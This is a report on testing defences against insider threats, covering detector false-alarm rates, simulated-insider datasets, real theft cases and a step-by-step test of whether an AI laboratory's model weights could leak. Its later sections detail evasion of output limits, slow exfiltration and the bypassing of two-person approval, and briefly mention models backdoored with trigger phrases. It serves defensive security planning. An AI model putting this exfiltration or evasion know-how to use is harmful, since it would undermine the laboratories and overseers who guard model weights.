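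The players also had to keep each theft separate from their ordinary work so that the intermediary could extract it from the records. A real thief can open one forbidden file between two routine ones. Maloof and Stephens reply that many insiders act in concentrated bursts when an opportunity arises.

### How many honest people a detector flags

A false-alarm rate of 1.5% sounds low, but thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is stealing, and a detector that performs as well as Elicit did. Each day the detector has an 84% chance of flagging the thief, and it flags about 75 of the 4,999 honest employees. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is then

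$$P(\text{thief} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.84 \times 1}{0.84 \times 1 + 0.015 \times 4999} \approx 1.1\%$$

The same detector looks much better when thieves are more common.

| One thief among | Honest people flagged per day | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1.5 | 36% |
| 500 people | 7.5 | 10% |
| 1,548 people, as in the Elicit test | 23 | 3.5% |
| 5,000 people | 75 | 1.1% |

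Among 5,000 people, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.017%, nearly 90 times lower, for half of the flagged people to be thieves.

A company might reduce the work by checking only people whom the detector flags two days in a row. If false alarms were random, only about one honest person in 5,000 would qualify. But administrative staff made up 10% of the users in the Elicit test and caused 39% of the false alarms, because their jobs involve handling many documents from many departments. With that split, about two honest people in 5,000 would qualify, even if chance alone decided who was flagged within each group. The true number is probably higher, because someone whose work looks suspicious one day usually does similar work the next. The rule would also miss anyone who finished stealing in a single day, as one of the Elicit players did.

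Maloof and Stephens argue that organisations guarding national secrets will tolerate many more false alarms than others, and that analysts could quickly clear innocent people because Elicit showed them each person's job and past activity. If a check takes five minutes, one analyst could do 75 in a little over six hours. Staying attentive through years in which every flagged person turned out to be honest would be harder.

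### The same task with two intentions

Besides their intent, Elicit's players differed from their colleagues in knowing a lot about insider investigations. The Elicit work prompted MITRE to run an experiment with a proper control group. Caputo, Stephens and colleagues (2009), in *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness*, recruited 61 MITRE employees on the pretext of testing software that blocks keystroke logging, which let the researchers get consent for monitoring without revealing what they were looking for. The staff member who dealt with the participants did not know the hypotheses either.

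The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two roles. In both, the participant was in financial trouble and had to gather information on a topic. In the honest role, the participant researched it for a prominent team, where excellent work would bring a promotion. In the thief role, the participant had accepted a better-paid job elsewhere that required inside information about a sensitive contract. Everyone had ten hours over seven days on a monitored laptop and handed in their findings on a CD.

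The thieves delivered an average of 375 megabytes, compared with 69 megabytes for the honest participants. Thieves ran more searches and tended to keep whole documents, while honest participants picked out what they needed and organised it. The thieves also split their work into more sessions and read more pages through copies stored by search engines, which Caputo and colleagues interpret as attempts to avoid the monitoring.

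Random assignment makes it likely that the roles caused these differences, but the study does not show that a company could catch thieves by looking for large downloads. The averages do not show how far the two groups overlapped, and the researchers did not test a detector. Many honest employees also copy whole documents, for instance when they hand a project to a successor. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that the study also could not show how a thief mixes stealing with daily work, because participants would not accept monitoring software on their own computers.

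### Invented thefts in real records

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, collected records of the daily computer use of about 5,500 people for its ADAMS programme. They worked at an organisation whose identity remains secret. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013) how well their detectors found thieves in two months of these records.

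A red team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, invented thefts based on studies of real cases and added records of them to the data of suitable employees, so no one in the organisation had to play a thief. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) describe this kind of work as writing episodes of a fictional crime series and then casting real users whose jobs match the characters. Recasting an episode counts as a new test, so researchers can see whether a detector finds the same theft when somebody else commits it. A company could hardly repeat a theft like this with live testers.

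In the main scenario of the ADAMS test, three colleagues steal their employer's intellectual property to start a rival company. The red team spread the thefts over 13 users and 98 user-days (one user's activity on one day) in September, and over 6 users and 44 user-days in October. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

The main result was an AUC of up to 0.979, where AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen theft day above a randomly chosen honest one. Each month had well over 100,000 honest user-days, so at an AUC of 0.97, about 3% of them, or more than 3,000, rank above a typical theft day. The September results of three methods show why AUC alone is a poor guide for an analyst with limited time.

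| What the method looks for | AUC | Theft days in the top 500 | Theft days in the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that are unusual for that user | 0.970 | 3 of 98 | 72 of 98 |
| Days that are unusual compared with everyone else's that day | 0.863 | 20 of 98 | 57 of 98 |
| Signs of a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 43 of 98 | 48 of 98 |

Elicit produced 23 false alarms a day. An analyst who examined that many user-days each working day would get through about 500 in a month. For that analyst, the method with the lowest AUC is by far the best. It does well because it looks for the kind of theft the red team happened to insert, but it ranked many of the remaining theft days no better than chance and might be useless against a lone thief.

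Senator and colleagues write that their metrics are only as good as the inserted thefts. For instance, their detector for web activity did badly because the invented thieves rarely used the web. They did not yet consider the system ready for deployment. Young, Memory and colleagues later extended the work to eight months of records and to thefts that the developers had not anticipated. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, they report that their methods could detect a wide variety of thefts.

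In ADAMS, about one user in 500 was a thief. If real thieves are closer to one in several thousand, this ratio makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, as the table of false alarms shows. The method also assumes that a thief does everything an honest employee does in addition to stealing. A real thief might neglect ordinary work or stop stealing after a colleague asks an awkward question.

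### Why a new account has nothing to depart from

Senator and colleagues got their best overall results by comparing each day with the same user's other days. This method requires records of the user's earlier activity. One of Elicit's detectors, for example, uses earlier days to estimate how many documents a user opens in 15 minutes, and raises an alert when the count for the day's busiest 15 minutes is very improbable given that estimate.

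Suppose a clerk normally opens 20 documents a day and opens 60 on the day of a theft. The detector has a good chance of flagging the change. If a company gives testers a new account and they open 60 documents a day from the first morning, the detector will treat 60 as normal for that account, and the theft becomes part of the baseline. If the company instead sets the detector to treat every new account as suspicious, it will flag the testers, but it would also flag an honest new colleague. Neither test would show whether the detector would flag the clerk.

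A short history causes a milder version of the problem. If an honest employee's activity varies randomly from day to day without a trend, the chance that today is the busiest day so far is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of earlier days. After a five-day working week, an alarm for record days has a one in six chance of going off the next day. After 250 days, the chance is about one in 250. Even a well-disguised test account therefore needs months of ordinary use before the test begins.

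Elicit's players used their own accounts, and ADAMS gave its invented thieves the histories of real employees. The study laptops in the 2009 experiment had no history, so Caputo and colleagues could only compare the two groups with each other.

### When an honest person does something unusual

MITRE's later research casts doubt on the idea that unusual behaviour is a good sign of theft. MITRE (2024) counts three experiments with real employees on live company networks, in 2008, 2018 and 2021, and warns that there are "no silver bullets" for identifying insiders early. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes the 2021 experiment, in which 150 employees searched for sensitive internal information, collected it and sent it outside the network. One group did so as part of a job for a government customer. A second had nearly the same instructions but sent the information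 to a competitor. The third, made up of people with deep expertise in cyber attack and defence, also played thieves.

Sensors recorded each person during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. MITRE reports finding useful combinations of warning signs and no major differences between remote and office workers. It also concludes that anomaly detection, software that guards against data leaks, and frameworks designed for external attackers were "not helpful for detecting insider risk". The one-page summary gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell how badly these tools performed.

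This seems to contradict ADAMS, where anomaly detection did quite well. Part of the difference probably comes from which honest people the thieves were compared with. In ADAMS, honest users were having ordinary days, so an unusual day was a reasonable sign of theft. In MITRE's experiment, the honest participants had just received an unusual assignment, so their behaviour would have departed from their own past much as the thieves' did. A real company has both kinds of honest employee, so it needs to find a theft among thousands of routine days, which ADAMS tests better, and to tell that theft from an urgent project, which MITRE's experiment tests better.

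### Data in which nobody is real

Privacy rules make records like those in ADAMS hard to share, so the programme also used artificial data. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes how they simulated 500 days of computer records for a large organisation. Each simulated employee has a personality, friends, interests and a level of job satisfaction. In one scenario, an employee who keeps their job after layoffs in their group becomes unhappy, arrives late more often and uploads documents to a file-sharing service. Researchers call this data the CERT dataset.

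Glasser and Lindauer chose most of the settings "largely ad hoc" because they had no comparable real data. They therefore say that the data can show whether a detector finds, for example, the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether heavy users are more likely to be thieves. The programmers also decided that unhappy simulated employees would arrive late. The data were much cleaner than the real records the programme used later.

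For *TWOS*, Harilal, Toffalini and colleagues (2017) monitored six teams of four students during a five-day competition. They recorded 320 hours of activity, including 18 hours of students using someone else's account and at least two cases of a traitor within a team. That is too few traitors to measure a detection rate, and students trying to win a game have little in common with staff doing a job. The records are public, so anyone can examine them for examples of either behaviour.

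The *System for Prediction and Early Detection of Insider Attacks (SPEDIA) Dataset* (2025) comes from a 30-day exercise in which technically trained people carried out insider attacks. Its honest activity was simulated and supplemented with events from the CERT dataset. This reverses the ADAMS arrangement and has a serious drawback: a detector could score well by learning to distinguish human activity from simulated activity. Because the attacks follow ATT&CK, the dataset may also include little theft that breaks no technical rule.

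### Language models as employees

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to play both the thieves and their honest colleagues. *Chimera* (Yu, 2025) introduces one such system. Each model acts as one employee with a role, responsibilities and a basic personality, according to Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025). The resulting records can contain much richer detail than the CERT data, whose makers struggled to generate convincing emails and documents.

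Yu tested existing detectors on the new records. They reached an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.99 on the CERT data. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of thefts found, and 1 is a perfect score. The drop suggests that near-perfect scores on the CERT data were a poor measure of how good the detectors were. The new data are harder but not necessarily more realistic, because thieves would also be harder to find if the simulation made honest employees behave too erratically.

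*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) uses language models for both sides of the test. Models wrote the log messages, 1% of which contained signs of an insider, and models then searched for those signs. This is circular, because a model may detect a thief invented by another model more easily than a real one. The 1% share is also far above what a company should expect. With a detector as accurate as Elicit, an alert would be about 30 times as likely to be correct at that share as with one thief in 5,000.

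A more promising change is to add innocent people who look guilty. *LEGION* (2026) tests whether language models can investigate incidents in the records of a simulated company. Its designers added honest late-night sessions, logins by travelling staff, bulk file operations and clusters of failed logins, because all four trigger common detection rules. This gives a simulation some of the benefit MITRE got from its honest participants, at much lower cost. But the designers still have to think of every innocent explanation themselves, whereas real employees keep producing new ones.

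### What role-play can add to a field test

The 2009 experiment changed only the role, and ADAMS ran many detectors on the same thefts, whereas CISA tested two very different organisations. Controlled comparisons are the main reason to run experiments as well as field tests.

The volunteers in MITRE's experiments had permission to steal and could not lose a job or go to prison for it, so they may have taken more than a real thief would dare to, or tried less hard to avoid notice. They may also have been calmer, which could have made them harder to spot, so the direction of the error is uncertain. Randomisation does not remove the error, because even a fair comparison between honest volunteers and pretend thieves can give the wrong size for the difference between honest staff and real thieves. Caputo and colleagues found that it took considerable effort and repetition to make participants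 understand why their role mattered, although most then played it fully.

A company can use the same kind of control group in its own simulated-insider test. It could ask five employees with established accounts to copy harmless marked files as if for a competitor, and five others in similar jobs to gather the same files for a plausible honest project. The security analysts would not be told about either group. If they investigated all ten employees, their monitoring would be catching the simulated thefts but not distinguishing them from honest work. Afterwards, the company could pair each simulated thief's records with those of an honest employee and ask an analyst to pick the thief in each pair. An analyst who guessed would get all five right about 3% of the time.

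## What real insiders did, compared with simulated ones

The volunteers in MITRE's experiments risked nothing by stealing. Court papers and company statements describe real insiders who risked their jobs or prison, and one who refused to help. These cases show which parts of an insider's conduct a test can reproduce when it starts from simulated insider access.

### An engineer who copied files for nearly a year

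Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres for training AI models. The job gave him permission to read confidential files about the chips, the machines built around them and the software that coordinates them. In the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), prosecutors allege that he uploaded more than 1,000 such files to a personal account, at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The trade secrets they list concern chips, computing systems and networking, not model weights.

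Google restricted these documents to staff whose duties related to them, but this did not stop Ding because he was one of those staff. Google also logged file transfers and monitored some of them automatically. Prosecutors say the way he copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection.

Google noticed him in December 2023, after he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, Google learnt that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan. Google then cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

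A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August 2026 the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*) and is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US has also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

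The case is therefore good evidence that a trusted engineer can take a large quantity of AI secrets, but we can learn little from it about how a state recruits one. Even the role of private recruiters is unclear. The earliest job emails that prosecutors cite came from the head of a young Chinese company called Rongshu, three weeks after Ding's first upload. The company may have approached Ding earlier, or he may have begun copying on his own initiative. His lawyers argued that nothing showed he intended to use the documents for his own company or for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

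Ding's skill as a thief is also hard to assess. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The descriptions probably differ because the judge was first considering whether Ding worked for a government and then how severely to punish him.

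A test could reproduce Ding's access by giving testers a developer's established account, provided that they only read and copied documents, unlike Lang's testers, who hunt for passwords.

His pace is harder to reproduce. A thousand files in 49 weeks is about 20 a week, so a 12-week test at the same average rate would cover about 240. To take all 1,000 in that time, testers would have to copy four times as fast, which would probably make them easier to notice. Mint reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, which would halve these rates. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research and development company in the Los Angeles area, and the US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for him.

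A short test can also underestimate the defenders. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each week of noticing a thief who copies at Ding's pace. A 12-week test would end without an alarm 54% of the time, but a theft lasting 49 weeks would escape notice only 8% of the time. A test without an alarm would therefore not show that the company's monitoring can't catch a slow thief, though the company would still have reason to worry about how much the thief would take before being noticed.

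### An employee who reported the bribe

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov messaged a Tesla employee he knew from 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2020), he flew to the United States and drove to Nevada. He took the employee and two of the employee's associates on trips to the mountains, paid for everything and avoided appearing in photographs. The *Complaint* does not name the company, but Fortune (2020) identifies it as Tesla and quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, calling the plot "a serious attack".

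On 3 August, after an evening of heavy drinking, Kriuchkov told the employee he had come to offer him $500,000 from his group to put a malicious program into Tesla's network, either from a USB stick or by opening an email attachment. The group would then steal data and demand a ransom, while a flood of traffic from outside kept the security staff busy. When the employee hesitated, Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own share. By 18 August the price was $1 million, and the group also wanted information about Tesla's network to help it develop the program.

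The employee told Tesla's security office, Tesla told the FBI, and the FBI recruited the employee as a source. Kriuchkov later pleaded guilty, and the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* credits the company and the FBI with stopping the plot before it did any damage. Because agents were monitoring the recorded negotiations over payment, the employee may have behaved quite differently from one who meant to go through with the plot.

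The accomplice clicker would be the closest starting point for a simulation, since the group mainly needed someone to run a program on a computer inside the company. But the simulation would leave out the employee's decision to report the offer, which was the defence that worked.

Testers can't easily measure how many employees would make the same decision. The ECB lists bribing staff among the actions a bank may forbid its testers to take, and a fake bribe might damage trust even if nobody accepted it. A company can still test what happens after an employee decides to report. A volunteer could tell a supervisor about a made-up bribe offer, and the control team could record how long the report took to reach someone able to act on it. If the supervisor told the volunteer to ignore the offer, the company would have found a serious weakness without tempting anyone.

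### Support agents who sold customer records

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer support workers outside the United States. The workers used their own permissions to copy customers' names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, according to iProUP's *Coinbase rechaza extorsión de u$s20 millones y ofrece recompensa para identificar hackers*. They also copied training materials and internal communications, which could help the criminals impersonate Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over money. The workers could not access passwords or private keys, or move customers' funds.

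Coinbase spoke of a "group" of bribed agents. Xakep's *Представители Coinbase подтвердили утечку данных некоторых пользователей* (2026) reports that there were two, both employed by the outsourcing company TaskUs, and that almost 70,000 customers were affected. In either case, a few people with modest permissions caused great harm. The breach cost Coinbase $400 million, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*. Customers are also suing TaskUs for failing to protect their information. In July 2026 a judge removed some claims from the suit, according to Perera's *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (2026).

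The support agents at Coinbase stole customer records without gaining any further access. If testers were given a support agent's login and failed to reach a flag of domain control, the company might wrongly conclude that a support agent could do little damage. Customer records would be a more useful flag. The company could invent several hundred customers who had never contacted support and ask a few volunteer agents to look them up over several weeks. It would then learn whether anyone noticed agents opening records without a customer's request, and whether several agents each opening a few records attracted less attention than one agent opening many.

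Coinbase announced the theft days after receiving a demand for $20 million, but it may have had earlier suspicions that it did not publish. After the theft, the company announced more investment in detecting insiders. In a later case, Coinbase said its own security team had detected a contractor who improperly accessed the data of about 30 customers. The loss in the second case was much smaller, which may be due to this investment or to a single contractor taking less.

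An insider can also help without copying any files. Xakep reports that a hacking group bribed an employee of CrowdStrike, a security company, to provide screenshots of internal systems. The IAEA would call this person a passive insider. A test could represent the help by giving the testers similar screenshots at the start, which would show how useful the screenshots were to an attacker but not whether the company could have noticed an employee taking them. If the employee had photographed the screen with a phone, there might have been no trace on the network.

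### Which start would have come closest

The three best-documented cases would need quite different tests.

| Case | Access and knowledge | Time | How it came to light | Closest simulated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Documents he needed for work, and three years' knowledge of the systems they described | 49 weeks from first to last upload in the main theft | A later upload, then news of his company | A developer's established account, used for ordinary reading and slow copying |
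| Tesla employee | A position from which he could run a program, and knowledge of the network | Five weeks from first contact to the last meeting, with no attack | He told his employer | An accomplice who runs the testers' program |
| Coinbase support agents | Customer records, and familiarity with support work | Theft in early 2025, announcement in May | The announcement followed an extortion demand | Several support agents' accounts, with customer records as the flag |

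A granted login reproduces an insider's permissions better than anything else about the insider. If the company copies a real support agent's permissions exactly, the testers can find every record the agent could open, including some the company did not know were accessible. Which records an agent can open is often the most urgent question, and testers can answer it in a few days without imitating the agent's character or habits.

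Some employees are already disloyal when they are hired, such as the North Korean workers who have obtained remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The closest simulation is to have a tester hired as staff. Giving the tester an existing employee's login would skip the application, interview and identity checks, which are the company's best chance to catch such a worker.

### What a login leaves out

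Testers who are given an insider's login lack the knowledge of someone who has done the job for years. Ding could choose from documents about systems he had worked on, whereas testers with the same permissions might spend weeks opening the wrong ones and could raise an alarm that Ding would never have caused. A company can partly correct for this by asking an experienced engineer which ten documents a rival would most want, then telling the testers. If the testers then take the documents unnoticed, the result is evidence of what an experienced engineer could do, but it might be too pessimistic for a new employee, who would have to search.

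Colleagues also do favours for someone they know. While Ding was in China in December 2023, another employee, whom NDTV Profit identifies as an intern, scanned Ding's badge at his American office on three days to make it look as if he was there. The deception was obvious, but the intern may not have known about any theft. Testers who have only a login cannot ask for such a favour, and a stranger who asked would probably arouse more suspicion than Ding did.

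The badge scans that hid Ding's absence could also have exposed him. Google's systems could raise an alert if someone used an employee's account in one place and the employee's badge in another, as would have happened if Ding logged in from China on a day when the intern scanned Ding's badge in the United States. Prosecutors do not say whether this happened. A test that uses only computer accounts cannot show whether a company compares login and badge records, but a volunteer can test this by working from home while a colleague scans the volunteer's badge at the office. The company should promise in advance not to punish a colleague who agrees.

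Hesitation is just as hard to reproduce. To persuade the Tesla employee, Kriuchkov had to travel, pay for outings and keep returning with better terms. Each meeting gave the employee another chance to refuse, and the messages left evidence. Testers who start with a cooperating employee assume that the recruitment has already succeeded.

Behaviour that has nothing to do with computers may also expose an insider. Ding spent five months in China while Rongshu was raising money, then started his own company, presented it to investors and resigned from Google. Google did not know that he had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January, but it learnt of the investor presentation in time to lock his laptop before that date. Testers who play the clerk for three weeks have no outside job that could expose them in this way.

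A company could test this without staging a theft by inventing an employee. It could give a manager the employee's resignation letter, the security team a minor file-transfer alert, and a third colleague a report that the employee was running another business. The exercise would show whether the three people pass on what they know to someone who can put it together, and how long this takes. But people who know they are in an exercise are likely to share more than they normally would.

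### The insiders who are missing

Published cases can mislead designers of realistic simulated insiders, because they mostly describe people who were caught. Suppose that half of a hundred insiders are careful and half are careless, and that companies catch 10% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones. Only five of the 35 people caught would be careful, so someone who studied those 35 would conclude that one insider in seven is careful, when the true figure is one in two. A survey of thousands of known cases would have the same flaw, and would also provide little evidence about which defences would catch the insiders that nobody found.

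Google found Ding's main theft after he uploaded more files from China and it learned of his company. Otherwise, he might have left Google with the files, and his case might be missing from the record because nobody had a reason to search his earlier activity. A simulated insider modelled on the published case would repeat the mistakes that exposed him. Testers would do better to repeat the copying without those mistakes and see whether anything else would have caught him.

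Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that his group had successfully done the same thing several times, and he named some of the companies. If this was true, other employees accepted the money. But his claim is weak evidence, because he was trying to recruit the employee and had reason to make the plan sound safe and routine.

In the published accounts of the Google, Tesla and Coinbase cases, nobody threatened an employee. This does not mean that coercion is rare, because an employee who gives in to a threat may be too frightened to report it, and an employer that finds the theft may assume the employee was an ordinary thief. Both may also prefer to keep the matter private. Coercion is more visible in robberies. In the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, criminals held the relatives of staff hostage to force the staff to help them.

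Testers could reproduce those staff members' access by borrowing their keys and following their usual routine. They would learn what the keys opened and whether a second person had to approve removing the money, but not whether a colleague would have noticed that a staff member was frightened or whether the frightened person would have risked asking for help.

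## Representing a recruited or coerced employee of an AI laboratory

Published cases reveal little about how often outsiders bribe or threaten AI laboratory staff, so test planners have to rely partly on expert judgement. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 attack vectors for stealing a model's weights. Five work through people: bribing or persuading an employee, extorting one, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the whole company, and getting its leaders to allow access.

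### How likely experts think bribery and threats are to work

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their staff, time and money, and asked experts how likely an attacker in each class would be to succeed with each attack vector. The table gives the probabilities that RAND's scores from 1 to 5 represent.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Bribery or extortion succeeds | Planted candidate succeeds |
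|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with fewer resources but significant access | 60–80% | Up to 20% |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 60–80% | 40–60% |
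| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% |

These figures are for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, carried out by the most capable attacker in each class. The operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The figures do not measure the share of employees who would take a bribe.

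RAND interviewed 32 experts, but only two specialised in insider threats, and most of the 32 commented on a minority of the vectors. The scores roughly summarise their opinions, which varied widely on human intelligence. The experts agreed more that insiders in general are a significant risk. Bribery and extortion got the same score as each other in every class, but this may only mean that a five-point scale is too coarse to separate them.

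In describing extortion, RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, which seems to conflict with the low scores for amateurs. Perhaps the experts thought that an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could not choose the right employee or use that employee's access.

### Why a second group of experts was more worried

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's method to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Their experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs.

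The main evidence came from a RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts in security engineering and AI research, safety, hardware and software security took part, ten of them in person. They filled in a structured assessment beforehand, and RAND held follow-up interviews with some of them. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale.

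Yes-or-no answers can make agreement among experts look like certainty. Suppose 16 of the 20 experts think an amateur has a 55% chance of success, and so answer yes. If the score is the share of yes answers, the attack gets 80%, although none of the experts thinks it is that likely to work.

The difference between the two reports also comes from what the attacker wants. An engineer can explain a training technique in a short conversation but can't pass on a terabyte of weights that way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added coaxing information out of staff and approaching former employees to their list, and an amateur might manage either. Their result suggests that a laboratory should give its simulated insider more than one flag, because a test that covers only the weights would miss an employee who reveals how the company trained its model. It is poor evidence that an amateur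 could obtain the weights by befriending an engineer.

### What RAND asks of a test

RAND matches the attacker classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL2 is meant to stop most professional opportunists. Its threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers crime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.

At SL3, RAND wants a well-funded, elite outside team to test the laboratory. The team receives the system's design and code, employee credentials, and any other access or information it requests to test other parts of the system. This is much more generous than the European leg-up rules, under which testers normally get help only when they cannot advance on their own.

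Reviewers get this generous access because of how RAND defines a defence. An SL3 laboratory needs two independent layers, each of which should hold even if the other has failed completely. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. They can test the inner layer separately only if someone lets them past the outer one.

Testing goes further at SL4, the security level meant to stop most standard operations by leading states. A team starts at the server that stores the weights and looks for ways to get information out, while software placed beside the weights keeps trying to contact an address on the internet. European financial regulators advise against giving testers their target, but starting there makes sense here because the laboratory wants to learn how information could get out.

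Elite hackers given an employee's login have more technical skill than most employees but know less about the job. This makes them a poor stand-in for a disgruntled employee working alone, but a closer one for an employee recruited by a state, who can ask the state's experts what to do. RAND places insiders in OC3, but an engineer recruited by a state combines an insider's access with the resources of OC4 or OC5.

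In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that teams from the US intelligence community test the security of AI infrastructure. They mainly worry about attackers who tamper with a model, for instance by training it to behave maliciously when it sees a trigger phrase, and they list insiders among the likely attackers. A simulated-insider test could cover this by adding the objective of changing the training data unnoticed, without changing the access granted.

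### Reading a laboratory's promise

Several AI companies have published voluntary frameworks that match safety requirements to their models' capabilities. RAND wrote in 2024 that these frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures.

The wording of such a promise matters. A company at RAND's SL2 could truthfully say that it is protected against most professional hackers even if one of its own engineers could steal the weights. Readers can check whether the promise covers contractors, employees with authorised access to the weights, and staff who secretly work for a foreign state. They can also check whether any tester has started with an employee's access, because a test run from the internet would reveal little about the threat from any of these people.

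### One test, step by step

Suppose a laboratory keeps its best model in a one-terabyte file and has adopted many of RAND's SL3 controls. Nobody can read the weights directly. Fifty researchers run experiments on the model through an interface that limits how much data comes out, and 20 people may request full copies, but others must approve each request. The system logs every sensitive action, and staff cannot edit the log.

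The laboratory wants to know whether one employee working for an outsider could remove the weights. It could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the control team.** It includes a senior security manager, a lawyer and an engineer who can set up the access. None of them should be someone whose vigilance the test is meant to measure.
2. **Make a decoy.** The control team takes a model whose weights are already public, gives it an internal code name and protects it like the real one. The real weights never move, and if the decoy escapes, the laboratory loses nothing.
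3. **Write down the grant.** For each start, the team records the access and knowledge supplied, the controls to test and the results that would count as failure. Doing this beforehand stops anyone from redefining failure afterwards.
4. **Stay within the job.** For several weeks, the player uses only the permissions that come with the role.
5. **Go beyond the job.** From an agreed date, the player may also try to gain more access. The report gives the results of the two periods separately.
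6. **Score the result.** The control team records how much data left, whether anyone noticed, whether they identified the player, and how long this took.

The table sets out three different starts for the same decoy.

| Start | Access granted | Knowledge supplied | Controls tested | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Permission to run experiments on the decoy through the interface | How the interface works, and which experiments are routine | Limit on outgoing data, code review, monitoring for unusual use | More data leaves than the limit allows, or nobody asks about weeks of heavy, pointless use |
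| Infrastructure engineer | An engineer's permissions on the storage servers, and the right to request copies | Where the copies are, when the next planned copy is due, and who approves it | Two-person approval, logging | The player copies the file alone, a colleague approves without checking, or the log misses the copy |
| Guard or contractor | A badge, keys and a shift, but no network account | Camera positions and the dates of inspections | Locked doors, searches for devices, logging of visits | The player is alone with the servers, or a harmless device stays connected after the next search |

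### The researcher and the slow leak

In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may output one gigabyte a month. Under that limit, the player in a 12-week test could take out just under three gigabytes, about 0.3% of the decoy, so the test can show whether the limit works but cannot reproduce the whole theft.

RAND warns that a copy of a model with four bits per weight can still perform decently. If the laboratory stores 16 bits per weight, a thief needs a quarter of the file, or 250 gigabytes, which would take one researcher almost 21 years to steal. RAND also advises laboratories to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, or 100 gigabytes. Stealing that much would take one researcher more than eight years, but 50 researchers working together would need two months.

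RAND's example limits conflict for a file of this size. It suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights a year, which is ten gigabytes here, but 50 researchers using their full individual allowances could take out 600 gigabytes a year. A laboratory that copied only the individual allowance would have no effective limit on the group. To check that a group limit works, the control team could ask ten volunteers to use their full allowances on meaningless output in the same month. Their combined ten gigabytes would use up the year's total, so the system should stop them if they continue into the next month.

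RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate work. The test can provide some evidence on whether the limits hamper legitimate work if the control team also counts how often honest researchers reach them.

### The engineer and the second signature

The engineer's starting position is the most urgent of the three, because this person might be able to take the entire file at once. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. The main obstacle is that other people have to agree.

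In the test, the player asks a colleague who does not know about the test for a copy of the decoy, giving a plausible reason such as setting up a new data centre. If the colleague approves without checking whether the data centre exists, the second signature is only a formality. Under RAND's SL3 measures, a full copy also needs approval from a senior executive, such as the head of information security. This executive probably authorised the test and cannot respond naturally, so a deputy who does not know about it should handle the request.

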